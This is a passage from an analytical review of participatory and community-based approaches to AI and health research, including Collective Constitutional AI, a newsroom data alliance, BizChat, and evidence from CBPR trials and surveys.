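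*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, had already quoted the first figure from *Time* magazine. The 2026 article also covers a separate Māori voice model from Keegan, a university researcher who wants the three tribes of Katipa, a woman connected with the project, to be its guardians. A company has donated a year of hosting and computing power, so the tribes may become guardians of a model that soon needs new hosting.

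### Vetoes and ledgers

Most communities don't employ their own engineers, so they need a way to control systems that others run. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose that citizens, specialists and engineers make decisions together in five phases: framing the problem, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. They also call for community veto rights and shared checkpoints throughout. Before deployment, for example, citizens would help test the system, and a charter would say who is responsible if it causes harm. The partners would also agree on how long the model remains valid and what would trigger its withdrawal.

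The proposal is less clear about the veto. In the maintenance phase, citizens' assemblies or standing committees "may recommend updates, suspension, or decommissioning", which falls short of a veto. A working veto would need rules on who can use it, how quickly the operator must respond and what happens to the service in the meantime. For example, if the tenants could switch off the housing software overnight, the city would need staff ready to process applications by hand.

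A community's veto can also conflict with an organisation's legal duties. A hospital that is liable for its patients' safety can't easily promise to let a committee decide whether it keeps a tool running or stops using it. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not examine it in a working organisation.

The lifecycle was developed from a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 people: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, which is a serious gap in a proposal to share power with them. Mushkani and colleagues state that the lifecycle is still conceptual and that nobody has tested its feasibility, cost or effects, although one passage describes community feedback on a model's errors leading to the collection of more data, as if this had happened in a project.

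*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) offers a more concrete mechanism, a participation ledger, which is a permanent, machine-readable record that links people's contributions to the changes developers made. Suppose the city uses software to find missing documents in housing applications, and a tenant reports that it rejects employers' letters as proof of income. The ledger would work as follows.

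1. The tenant's report goes into the ledger as a contribution, with the terms of consent and payment.
2. The developers correct the software and record the change, citing the report that led to it.
3. They add a test, such as 20 applications with employers' letters that the software should accept.
4. They run the test on each new version and record the result.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community steward can issue a "capability voucher" asking the city to pause that function until the developers fix it.
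6. The tenant, or her association, earns "participation credits" when the test proves useful, which the city could convert into money.

The third and fourth steps seem the most valuable. People who attend a workshop usually can't tell whether an update two years later has undone what they asked for, but repeating a test would show this. Software engineers already use such tests to catch old faults that return, so this wouldn't require new technology.

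The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it. The city could write it into its contract with the supplier and block any release that fails a test. Without such a clause, the voucher would be only a documented request. The ledger records developers' own accounts of what they changed and why. Its design makes later tampering detectable, but a developer could still cite a tenant's report as the reason for a change that was already planned.

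Payment would need careful rules too. If contributors earned credits only when a test caught a fault, they would earn most from careless developers and nothing from good ones. A small payment each time the test runs would be steadier, and Mushkani's scheme allows for this. The ledger could also expose critics, such as a tenant who doesn't want her landlord or the city to trace a complaint to her, so the scheme permits pseudonyms and credits for whole groups.

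No project has used the ledger yet. Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted its format and compared its requirements with the public documents of four urban projects, including the one that retrained an image generator with Montréal community organisations. Only one of the four had specified its payment terms, and none had fully documented which contributions led to which changes. This is good evidence that such records are missing, but not that a ledger would make anyone act on them. Te Hiku's specialists, by contrast, have stopped a release, which took only a meeting and the authority to refuse.

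### A business-planning tool in Pittsburgh

Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (*Towards Designing for Resilience*, 2026) tried a lighter form of community control with BizChat, an AI tool that helps people write business plans. They used CBPR to design it and introduce it at Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh that supports women, gender minorities and people of color in business. One of the researchers had been a dues-paying member for years. The team had learned from earlier workshops at another local business centre that some business owners struggled with typing, passwords and files, and that few had time for lessons about AI.

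A user gives BizChat the address of a website or answers questions about the business. A language model collects facts such as the product and the intended customers, asks about any that are missing, and then drafts each section of the business plan. The user can edit the draft by typing or speaking, and can get a list of questions to take to a human adviser. BizChat also lists local grants, which the researchers keep up to date.

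The team held four workshops between January and August 2025. Of the 48 people who used the tool, 30 let the researchers study their data. Of those 30, 21 came from the workshops and nine had heard about the tool from others. The other 18 users, more than a third of the total, chose not to share their data and still had full use of the tool. The researchers also interviewed eight workshop participants and two people who support entrepreneurs.

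Participants liked how BizChat put their ideas into the language funders expect. Two said a draft used to take them six months and now took an hour or less. One of them, a jewellery and clothing designer, had a friend help with the financial projections and then used her plan to win a place at a major fashion event. Another participant met a fellow attendee every two weeks to improve their plans.

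BizChat's speed also had drawbacks. After the first draft, the 20 users whose edits the team could count made, on average, fewer than one manual edit and accepted fewer than one AI suggestion. A designer with 15 years in business wanted to think through his plans, but because he had a website, BizChat skipped the questions and produced a finished document. He felt less ownership of the result. A consultant who advises small firms asked whether the tool was making up details it couldn't find on a user's website, and worried that people would not challenge text that sounded convincing.

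The sharpest criticism concerned consent. The researchers had advertised the workshops as business planning and barely mentioned AI, to avoid scaring people away. One interviewee, who avoids AI for political, environmental and creative reasons, objected that this made using it seem normal and harder to refuse. Romero Lauro and colleagues accept the point and recommend that future workshops make AI's role clear from the start. People can't properly decide whether to use an AI tool if they learn about it only after they arrive, so this was a surprising lapse in a project that took such care over research consent.

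Two participants wanted to run their own workshops, one in her garage with food for 10 to 15 people, the other at a library. The second, who mentors young adults, said, "If I did it, they'd believe it." Romero Lauro and colleagues conclude that communities may care more about owning the process (who introduces a tool, to whom and how) than about owning the software. They suggest letting local organisers change BizChat's questions and influence which repairs come first.

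This is sensible for business owners who do not want to manage a server, but it leaves the other powers with the researchers and their suppliers. The team first used open-source models on a private server, but switched to OpenAI's models because the open-source ones were too expensive to run at a comparable speed and too hard to keep up to date. Each commercial provider sets its own rules on keeping users' data, which worried owners who had business ideas to protect. Prototype could decline to hold another workshop, and its staff checked the generated plans and the study's findings, but it could not have kept BizChat running without the researchers.

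The study shows that a community setting can help people use an AI tool and question it. The researchers did not formally evaluate the plans, partly because of turnover among Prototype's leaders, so the study can't establish how good they were. Only four people completed the final survey. The researchers also did not observe whether the two participants ever held their own workshops, which would have been the best test of whether the community could continue on its own.

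### Why tools lapse

Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, three of whom had tools that fell out of use after the handover. Those three said this happened either because the project had ended and the researchers had moved to other universities, or because the non-profit had fundamentally changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete.

The second problem can arise from a reasonable change to a form. For example, a shelter's model might use the number of nights a person has slept outside. If the shelter shortens its form to ask only whether the person has slept outside "recently", the model no longer receives the number it needs. The staff will notice if the model stops working. But if the software fills the gap with a zero, the model will keep producing scores and may rank the people in most danger last.

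One collaboration broke down just before deployment, although the non-profit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The researcher thought in hindsight the staff should have attended far more meetings, including the technical ones, so that they felt part of the work. That might have helped, but it would have taken time from staff who had other work to do. Another interviewee said there was little funding for maintaining systems, a problem that short funding cycles make worse.

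These are the researchers' explanations, and the non-profits might have others. An organisation may let a tool lapse because it was never very useful, and its staff may be too polite to tell the people who built it for free. A tool's disappearance is not always a failure. A shelter whose needs change should be able to drop the software without feeling that it has let the researchers down.

Some benefits outlasted the software or didn't depend on it. One non-profit chose not to use the algorithm in its daily work, but the research had helped with its administration and services. Of the three researchers whose tools had lapsed, one said that a partner had gained new ways of collecting data, and another mentioned funding and a better understanding of AI. A researcher outside that group said that partners had gained legitimacy with government. These gains are worth having, though a non-profit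 that wanted better records could probably have got them more cheaply without an algorithm.

Partners can reduce the risk by planning the handover before they build anything. They would need to name who will maintain the system, set aside money for the work and list the data fields that nobody should change without checking the model. They should also run the system for a month without the researchers' help, while the researchers are still available to fix problems. If no one can take on the maintenance, the partners should agree on a date to switch the system off and a way to do the job without it.

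## Costs, institutional pressures and general-purpose models

Running a system under supervision for a month before handing it over takes staff time, and the years of meetings beforehand take far more. WeBuildAI took a year, the Montréal image generator took two, and the Alaska medevac team still had no model in its third year. HEROIC's first-year grant was $870,035, but this total is not broken down to show the cost of working with community organisations separately from the cost of data, computing and salaries.

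An invented three-year budget for the housing project gives a rough idea of what the community side alone might cost.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 12 board members | 4 hours a month each for 36 months, at $30 an hour | $51,840 |
| Half-time coordinator | $35,000 a year for 3 years | $105,000 |
| Childcare, food and interpreters | $400 for each of 36 meetings | $14,400 |
| Time of the tenants' association's director | 3 hours a week for 150 weeks, at $40 an hour | $18,000 |
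| Total | | $189,240 |

A two-hour workshop with twenty tenants at the same hourly rate would cost $1,200. The difference in cost alone can lead a well-meaning team to choose the workshop. More than half of the larger budget goes to the coordinator's pay, so a team that plans only for gift cards has left out the main expense. The last line of the larger budget is the easiest to leave out, because the director will probably do the work anyway.

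Research places a similar burden on online communities. For *Beyond the Individual*, Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) held nine workshops with members, organisers and researchers from four such communities, including Wikipedia and a history forum on Reddit. These communities attract many studies because their data and members are easy to reach, and they often depend on one person or a few "guardians" to protect them from harmful research. InTheRooms, a site for people recovering from addiction, charges for research and has employees coordinate it. The fee moves some of the cost to researchers but may exclude those with small grants.

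Zent and colleagues think CBPR deters many researchers because it requires a long commitment and questions that come from the community. They propose a lighter approach in which researchers learn a community's norms, respect its oversight, give something back and help sustain its resources. This seems right for a student who wants to study how a forum answers questions. But the student still chooses the research question, so it isn't an easier way to get what CBPR offers. They also intend it for research that fits the community's values, so it would not help tenants who oppose a ranking altogether.

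### What employers and funders reward

Most of the 12 people Delgado and colleagues interviewed had wanted to share more power than they did. Seven worked at universities, three in industry, one at a non-profit and one in the public sector.

The academics needed to publish quickly, find money for their students and meet tenure requirements. Many university projects also last only one semester, enough time for a monthly board to meet about four times. One researcher had started a multi-year project "in the hope that I would get external funding down ...". If the money doesn't come, the researcher can write up the partial results and move on, but the partners will have given their time to an unfinished project.

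In companies, participation had to fit formal targets, which one interviewee said "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down". If a product team has to reach a certain number of customers by June, a workshop that improves the sign-up page helps it meet that target, while one that raises doubts about the product makes the target harder to meet. Commercial interest in participation also complicated the work, because teams then had to include people who mattered to the business or to the project's sponsors. One interviewee had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change their plans for participants.

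Public-sector teams faced a growing list of stakeholders, including agencies, judges, attorneys and IT contractors. The law could also exclude the people most affected. A social welfare researcher pointed out that children have no say in such systems because they can't legally make decisions. That is a reason not to ask children to sign agreements, but researchers could still ask them what they think, where ethics rules allow it, or recruit adults who went through the system as children.

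Delgado and colleagues invited 23 people to be interviewed, and everyone they interviewed had published a paper on a participatory project. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how these pressures shrink a project, but they don't show how many projects the same pressures prevented.

### Inside commercial laboratories

In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues asked similar questions inside the companies that build AI. They work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people at commercial laboratories and three outside experts.

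Almost all the interviewees approved of public participation, either because they thought it was right or because they thought it would make better products. Yet most listed methods they had heard of rather than used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues conclude that the laboratories' scattered efforts gave participants no power over decisions.

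Cost was one obstacle to participatory work. An interviewee at a large company said, "You actually have to invest before you need something from people," and the return on that investment is hard to quantify. Another interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but expected other research, such as making language models truthful, to come first. Few practitioners had trained in social science or worked with community groups. It was also unclear whose job participation was, and employers did not reward the people who took it on.

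More money would not have solved every problem. One interviewee had enough funding and support but was pressured to produce the desired result, and was told to "go back and get a different answer". A company that pays for a consultation can always press for a different answer unless participants can independently publish what they told it. Companies also have little reason to publish their own accounts, which might reveal commercial secrets or attract bad press, so the next team has to learn from scratch.

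Groves and colleagues sent 47 direct invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in participation or ethics. Participatory practice was therefore probably more limited elsewhere in the industry than these interviews suggest.

The interviews ended about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and companies have since asked the public for more input. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) describes several such exercises, including OpenAI's programme of grants for "democratic inputs" to AI. But the people consulted still had little say over what the companies built. In 2026 Ziems and colleagues wrote that most users have relatively little influence on the design of language models. Users can now personalise a model, for example by having it remember their preferences. A tenant can get shorter answers in Spanish this way,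 but it gives her no influence over how the housing office uses the same model.

### Making participation a condition

Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some kind of regulation to encourage participation. Two suggested borrowing from the US approval process for medical devices, where they said the regulator requires patient involvement. Another expected a "cat and mouse game" in which companies would look for ways around any rule.

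Funders can already impose such a condition, as HEROIC's did. But HEROIC's developers may have wanted partners even without the condition, and the community organisations still joined too late to influence what data hospitals collect.

A badly written rule would be easy to satisfy. For example, Allegheny County could have met a requirement for "community engagement" with its six meetings, without inviting any of the families its tool would score. A better rule would name the decisions that partners must approve and send part of the grant directly to them. It could also require the team to publish what the partners asked for and what changed as a result. A funder could hold back the money for building a model until the partners had agreed in writing on the model's purpose.

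Grant conditions don't bind companies that don't need grants, which is the main argument for a legal duty to involve affected people. However, a duty on every developer would send all of them to the same few organisations. If 200 companies each needed 20 hours a year from a national disability group, that would be 4,000 hours of work, or roughly two full-time jobs. Unless the law also made the companies pay, the duty would add to the group's unpaid work, and the group might start approving things it had no time to read.

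### The participatory ceiling

CBPR fits a system to one community, but a company that builds a general-purpose model hopes to sell the same model to hospitals, schools and landlords in many countries. Suresh and colleagues call such systems foundation models, because other developers build on them. They reviewed the main ways people outside a company contribute to a foundation model. People rate its answers, propose rules for its behaviour, try to provoke faults so that developers can fix them, or advise on its use in a field such as maternal health. Nearly all of this consisted of consulting people or including them in discussions. Suresh and colleagues call this limit on participation the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it.

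Companies that build general-purpose models have little incentive to share control. They answer to shareholders and often deny liability for what customers do with their products, and a community partner might criticise them in public. Participating well also depends on knowing a particular situation. A teacher can say a great deal about a tutoring program for her own classroom, but her experience is much less useful if a company asks her whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

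Only the first of these is a matter of who owns the model. A public body that built one would have no shareholders, but it would still have to serve everybody. Money is also only part of the difficulty. If partnerships in 1,000 places each cost a tenth of HEROIC's first-year grant, the total would be about $87 million a year, which a large AI company could pay. But the company would then have 1,000 partners who wanted different things from one model. Tenants might want it to refuse to rank families, while a housing office short of staff might want it to rank them. The company would have to choose between them or look for a compromise, and each partner would have very little influence. The problem gets worse when developers keep retraining a system on new data, because it is then unclear, as Delgado and colleagues point out, when and how often to bring people back.

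Suresh and colleagues therefore propose adding opportunities for people to participate in designing what is built on top of a foundation model. One of their examples is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients.

| Layer | Who would control it | What they could decide or provide |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The company that trains the general model | Basic abilities, and a response to demands from the other layers |
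| Subfloor | Patient groups, non-profits or similar bodies in one field | Shared recordings of dialects and accents, and checks for known risks |
| Surface | A particular clinic, with its patients and staff | Whether to use the tool at all, how patients opt out, and local tests |

The subfloor, or middle layer, is the new idea. A single clinic may not have enough recordings of a dialect to find out whether the software misunderstands it, but patient groups from many towns could pool theirs. The clinic could then rely on their results and use its own meetings to decide whether it wants software listening in the examination room. Groups in the middle layer can also bargain with the company that makes the underlying model. One writer who objects to the use of her articles as training data has little leverage, but a union could negotiate a licence for thousands of writers.

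The plan is hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each of their three case studies with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that the plan could make it unclear who is responsible for errors. If the software leaves a symptom out of a patient's record, the company, the patient groups and the clinic could blame one another. A middle layer that tried to represent everyone who uses English would have the same problem as the foundation, and all the layers need people with time to spare. A clinic's model also inherits faults from the model beneath it. The framework lets communities make real decisions about how the model is used, but the company would still decide whether to build the foundation and what to train it on, except where a middle layer had enough bargaining power to change those decisions.

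Another reply to the problem of scale is that other communities should reuse the process but need not adopt the same product. Te Hiku's project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools attempts this. Tenants in a second city could likewise copy the first association's agreement and list of questions, then reach a different decision about ranking. They would avoid having to invent a process but would save little of the $189,240, since the second board would have to hold its own meetings. Few communities could also train a large language model from scratch. The two replies work better together, with a shared middle layer for the technical work that no town can afford and a local process for the decisions.

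### Public rules for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented attempt to let the public directly shape a general-purpose model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the principles determine which of two possible answers the model should prefer. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write such a list.

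They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which the survey company's tools could not track. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data. A CBPR project would have tried to teach these people, which would have cost more. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

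The researchers then kept the statements with the widest support until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as pointing towards more democratic AI but also as a kind of majority rule. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and a statement needed the support of at least 72 per cent of each group. This protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but not a small community whose members are scattered across both groups. It also favours statements that hardly anyone would object to. Suresh and colleagues note that the procedure eliminated controversial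 questions, such as whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
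| Helpfulness, as human raters judged it | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Raters also compared how harmful the models were and found a small difference, equivalent to preferring one model about 53 per cent of the time. The paper labels this score as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

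Unexpectedly, the model trained on the public's principles reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants who asked for impartiality may have wanted exactly that, which is a reason not to judge public input by how closely the model's opinions match the public's.

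Because everything else was the same, the experiment is strong evidence that the change of constitution caused these differences. It is weaker evidence that public participation caused them, because the public's list was also worded more positively and was less repetitive. A list that a few experts wrote in the same style might have reduced bias as much. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

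The researchers set nearly all of the agenda. They wrote the moderation rules and 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to do so. The technical reason was sensible, but removing such statements limited participants to discussing what this training method could change. They had no vote on what data Anthropic used, who could buy the model or whether to release it. The 1,002 participants also had no power to stop the project, which Anthropic could have done at any time.

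### A language model for newsrooms

Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, focused on journalism instead of a whole country. Several of them had also worked on the layered framework, and here they tried to design a middle layer for journalism. Their partner, a senior product manager at a national news organisation, wanted to know how newsrooms could protect their articles from AI companies. The team planned to build a demonstration model from newsrooms' data, then decided that it first had to understand why newsrooms would or would not cooperate. It set its research questions together with the partner.

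The researchers interviewed 20 people for an hour each, including reporters, executives and union organisers, and offered each a $50 gift card, for a total of at most $1,000. Each interviewee saw an invitation to join an imaginary "Newsroom Tooling Alliance" and explained what was wrong with it. Some wondered whether large organisations would get more votes than small ones. One asked whether the alliance could pay as much for articles as OpenAI would. Another, at a unionised newsroom, feared that a separate deal over data "could potentially organize workers against each other".

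In the revised design, news organisations pool articles, and the alliance's staff use them to adapt an open model. Members vote on what the model may do and check its output. They can hold back material such as reporters' notes, and can withdraw their data later. The alliance shares revenue according to the amount and quality of the material each member contributes. A committee of journalists runs the alliance, which consults workers' representatives separately from management before a newsroom joins.

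This gives members much more power than Collective Constitutional AI gave its participants, but some members have more power than others. If most members vote for software that writes sports reports and a small weekly paper objects, the paper can leave with its archive, but its departure will barely affect the others. The largest chain in the alliance has something close to a veto in practice, because the project may collapse if the chain leaves. Readers and the people journalists write about have no seat on the committee.

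Tseng and colleagues also did not build a model or a prototype of their design. The product manager helped to set the agenda, but the others had only one interview with the researchers, about a proposal that was already written.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Newsroom Tooling Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults | One partner and 20 interviewees |
| Who set the agenda | Researchers, including Anthropic staff | Researchers and the partner |
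| What participants could decide | Which principles went into training | Nothing binding yet; members would vote on uses |
| Who could stop it | Anthropic | Members, by vote or by withdrawing data, if the alliance existed |
| What it produced | A trained and tested model | A design |

In April 2026 several of the same researchers brought about 40 journalists, technologists and organisers to Brown University to discuss what to do next. *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, 2026) reports that participants were interested in tools that newsrooms could share, such as LibreChat, an open-source chat interface that a newsroom can connect to its own archive. The organisers consider this more practical than fully independent models, which they leave for the longer term, when newsrooms are better organised. Newsrooms would have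 less control than the alliance had promised, because the interface still depends on someone's model.

The NewsGuild, an American union for media workers, has already achieved more. Its president told the workshop that 67 of its collective agreements contain terms on AI, such as allowing it to assist journalists but not to produce original work. These terms don't affect how anyone trains a model, but they bind the employer. The union has also held 99 strikes in five years, so reporters whose editors break the terms can object without waiting for another workshop.

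## Reported outcomes and the strength of the evidence

Most participatory projects have no record of their achievements as simple as the NewsGuild's count of contracts and strikes. Success can also mean different things. For example, a housing model might be accurate but never be used, while the tenants who opposed it learn how to question the city's next plan.

| Outcome | A good measure | What machine-learning projects tend to report |
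|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Errors on new cases, counted separately for each group the model could fail | A score such as accuracy, often for everyone together |
| Use in practice | Records of who still uses the system a year after the handover, and how often they follow it | Early user numbers and users' opinions |
| Effects on people's lives | A comparison of people served with and without the system, such as how many families get a home | Little beyond simulations and individual stories |
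| A community's skills or power | Tests of new skills, and records of decisions the community changed or money it controlled | Partners' own accounts in interviews |

Templin and colleagues could report only how their model behaved on synthetic cases. The feminicide team could also count the groups using its alerts. The Pittsburgh food project simulated its effects on who would receive food.

Züger, State and Winter (2026) write in *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects* that many projects promising AI "for good" are never evaluated for their actual effects. They propose that outsiders interview a project's team after deployment about how it governs the project, how it expects the system to help, and what social, environmental and economic effects the system has had. These interviews could reveal that a team never decided how to define success, but they couldn't establish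 what would have happened without the system, because that requires a comparison.

### The longer record in health

Health researchers have used CBPR for much longer than machine-learning researchers have, so they have had more time to collect evidence. Jagosh, Macaulay and colleagues (2012) carried out a realist review, a method for finding out what works, for whom and in what circumstances. Reviewers trace each result back to the project's context and to how people responded to what the project offered. The team began with 7,167 abstracts and ended with 23 partnerships.

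The reviewers found that partnerships could make research fit local culture and circumstances, help recruit participants and give partners new professional skills. Some conflicts led to useful negotiation. Results improved over time, work continued through gaps in funding, and partners started unplanned projects. The reviewers explain these benefits with "partnership synergy", the idea that partners who combine their skills and resources fairly can achieve more than they would alone. They also found negative cases and concluded that the benefits depended on context.

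A realist review doesn't estimate how large a benefit is or how often it occurs. The 23 partnerships produced 276 publications, an average of 12 each, so they were probably more productive than most.

*A realist evaluation of community-based participatory research* (Jagosh, Bush and colleagues, 2015) followed up 11 of the same partnerships through interviews with 14 academics and 10 community members. Trust seemed to keep partnerships going. One doctor attended a community group's meetings for three years before she had any project to offer. The group then recommended her to a sister organisation working on asthma, which welcomed her at once. Another researcher thought that a community's "earned scepticism" had led to a better partnership than the enthusiasm of a neighbourhood that had never been exploited.

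These accounts are believable, but they come mostly from partnerships that lasted. Of the other 12 partnerships, three were no longer active, seven didn't reply and two declined. The researchers had also asked the academics to suggest which community partners to interview. *Realising the promise of participatory action research in health*, a newer review of 91 publications, puts more emphasis on power. It finds that partners need to attend deliberately to how power shifts at each stage, including when they start collaborating.

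### Asking partners how well it went

Oetzel, Wallerstein and others have tried to test these explanations quantitatively. They use the CBPR conceptual model, a diagram in which local context shapes how partners work together, which shapes the research and eventually its outcomes. For the first test, reported in *Impact of Participatory Health Research* (2018), they identified 294 federally funded projects in the United States. The leaders of 200 projects answered a questionnaire about facts such as the budget. In a second questionnaire, 450 leaders and partners rated their relationships, their work and its results.

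The table gives each measure's correlation with long-term outcomes (changes in policy, health and the community). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Source | Correlation with long-term outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values and principles | Ratings | 0.47 |
| Synergy | Ratings | 0.43 |
| Quality of relationships | Ratings | 0.38 |
| Shared control of resources | Facts from the leader | 0.24 |
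| Community involvement in research tasks | Ratings | 0.20 |
| Share of the budget going to the community | Facts from the leader | 0.09 |
| Approval by a tribal government or health board | Facts from the leader | 0.01 |

The outcomes were also ratings, mostly from the same people who rated the relationships, so the results don't establish that good relationships matter more than money or formal approval. One question asked how much the project "did or will" improve the community's health, and someone who enjoys working with her partners will probably give a hopeful answer. Facts about budgets and approval are less open to this bias, but the correlations for two of them are too small to rule out chance. The exception, shared control of resources, is modest evidence that sharing power helps.

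For the second test, Oetzel, Boursaw and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring theoretical mechanisms of community-engaged research*, surveyed 453 people from 165 projects. They estimated how strongly each part of the model predicts the next. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a project one standard deviation higher on one measure tends to be half a standard deviation higher on the next, with the other predictors held constant. To follow a route through the model, multiply its coefficients. Structural governance, which covers community approval, joint decisions about resources and a shared budget, predicted more community involvement in the research (0.19). Involvement predicted benefits to the partners and their partnership (0.40), which predicted long-term outcomes (0.88):

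0.19 × 0.40 × 0.88 ≈ 0.07

The same calculation for "collective empowerment", which covers shared principles, fit with the community, influence and joint reflection, gives about 0.63 when all its routes are added together. Part of empowerment's large apparent advantage over governance may come from how the researchers measured the two. Partners rated empowerment in the same questionnaire as the outcomes, while the project leader reported most of the facts about governance separately.

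Partners can evidently get on well while academics do most of the research. Relationships scored 5.07 out of 6 on average, but community involvement in the research scored only 3.45. In 81 of the 165 projects, partners reported strong skills, empowerment and relationships but had weak governance, and this combination was the poorest match for high community involvement.

Neither survey followed projects over time, so good results may have improved the relationships rather than the reverse. In the second survey, project leaders chose which partners would receive the questionnaire, and 266 academics responded, compared with 186 community partners. Most of the projects had at least two years of funding left when the researchers selected them, so many respondents were probably predicting their long-term outcomes, which are labeled "projected" in the survey.

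### What controlled trials add

Trials can measure people's health directly and compare it with the health of people who were not in the programme. O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*, combined 131 controlled studies, most of them American. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For health behaviour, such as diet or smoking, *d* was 0.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a programme did better than about 63 per cent of the comparison group. For health itself, such as weight or blood pressure, *d* was 0.16, which corresponds to about 56 per cent.

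These gains are worthwhile but may not last. In the 20 studies that measured behaviour again later, *d* was 0.09 (margin of error −0.23 to 0.34).

The review also compared ways of involving the community.

| The community's role | Effect on health behaviour (*d*) | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members delivered the programme | 0.47 | 310 |
| Members collaborated on the design | 0.32 | 1,925 |
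| The community identified the need | 0.31 | 1,067 |
| Organisers consulted members on the design | 0.25 | 849 |

The largest effect appeared where community members delivered a programme that someone else may have designed. The effect was smaller where the community identified the need or shared in the design, although a supporter of CBPR would hope for the opposite. The differences could be due to chance, and small studies often produce larger effects than big ones, so the table doesn't prove that delivery matters most. It also doesn't support the claim that more power over the design leads to better health.

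Most of the trials couldn't have tested that claim, because just 13 of the 131 compared two programmes that differed only in community involvement. Suppose trained neighbours visit one group of new mothers at home, while another group gets the usual care. If the visited mothers breastfeed for longer, the visits helped, but visits from a nurse might have helped just as much.

Trials in poorer countries have tested stronger forms of participation. *Community-led strategies for communicable disease prevention and management* (Indravudh, McGee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 trials in which researchers randomly assigned whole villages or districts, and communities had real authority over at least one stage. These programmes could improve behaviour related to diarrhoeal disease, HIV, malaria and neglected tropical diseases. The evidence on illness, deaths and social outcomes was less conclusive.

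Two of the trials came close to isolating the effect of greater participation, and only one found that it helped. In Ghana, every village in the trial had a community-led sanitation programme, and some also had training for local leaders. The villages with trained leaders had better access to latrines and less open defecation. In Malawi, researchers compared a similar programme with a version that made extra efforts to include people with disabilities, and found no difference in how many latrines people built or how accessible they were.

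Later reviews have also been positive. *Reintroducing community health psychology* (2026) cites recent reviews in which CBPR appeared to increase participation, improve mental and physical health and change behaviour. But the studies behind such reviews vary a great deal. *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions* covers 21 studies with Pacific populations, of which 19 reported positive outcomes. Only 11 measured health directly. Seven of those did not assign people at random, and of these, five reported improvements and two found no evidence of an effect. In one study, Marshallese patients' long-term blood sugar fell over 12 weeks after they watched a video made through CBPR. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because people often join a study when their blood sugar is unusually high. Two randomised trials, on blood pressure and blood sugar, also had positive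 results.

In other reviews, much of the reported benefit is the partners' own opinion. In *Participatory approaches in the development of health interventions for migrants*, the benefit that teams report most often is that participation made the intervention fit people better, which the teams assert rather than measure. *A review of reviews on principles, strategies, outcomes and impacts* lists 82 kinds of outcome from research partnerships, 26 of them negative or challenging. The most frequently reported outcome is that partners benefited personally. *Community participation in health services development, implementation, and evaluation* separates gains in the community from gains in health. It found eight studies that reported more knowledge or awareness and five that reported more confidence. These are real gains, but they don't show that participants had a vote in decisions.

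### Twenty-one health papers

In *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024) found community involvement in 21 of roughly 10,880 articles about AI in health care, which is the source of the 0.2 per cent figure that the Alaska medevac team cites. Community stakeholders helped to design the system in only one article.

Loftus and colleagues' search was narrow. An article's title or abstract had to contain "community" or "rural", a form of "engage" or "involve", and either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A paper on how patients co-designed a neural network could have failed all three conditions. They also searched only clinical databases, up to January 2023, and limited the results to clinical studies, so they would have missed most of what computer scientists publish at conferences. The search returned 86 records covering 45 distinct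 articles, 21 of which met the criteria.

They estimated the total instead of counting it. A broader search for health AI returned 20,791 records, and they assumed that it contained the same share of duplicates as the small one:

20,791 × 45/86 ≈ 10,880

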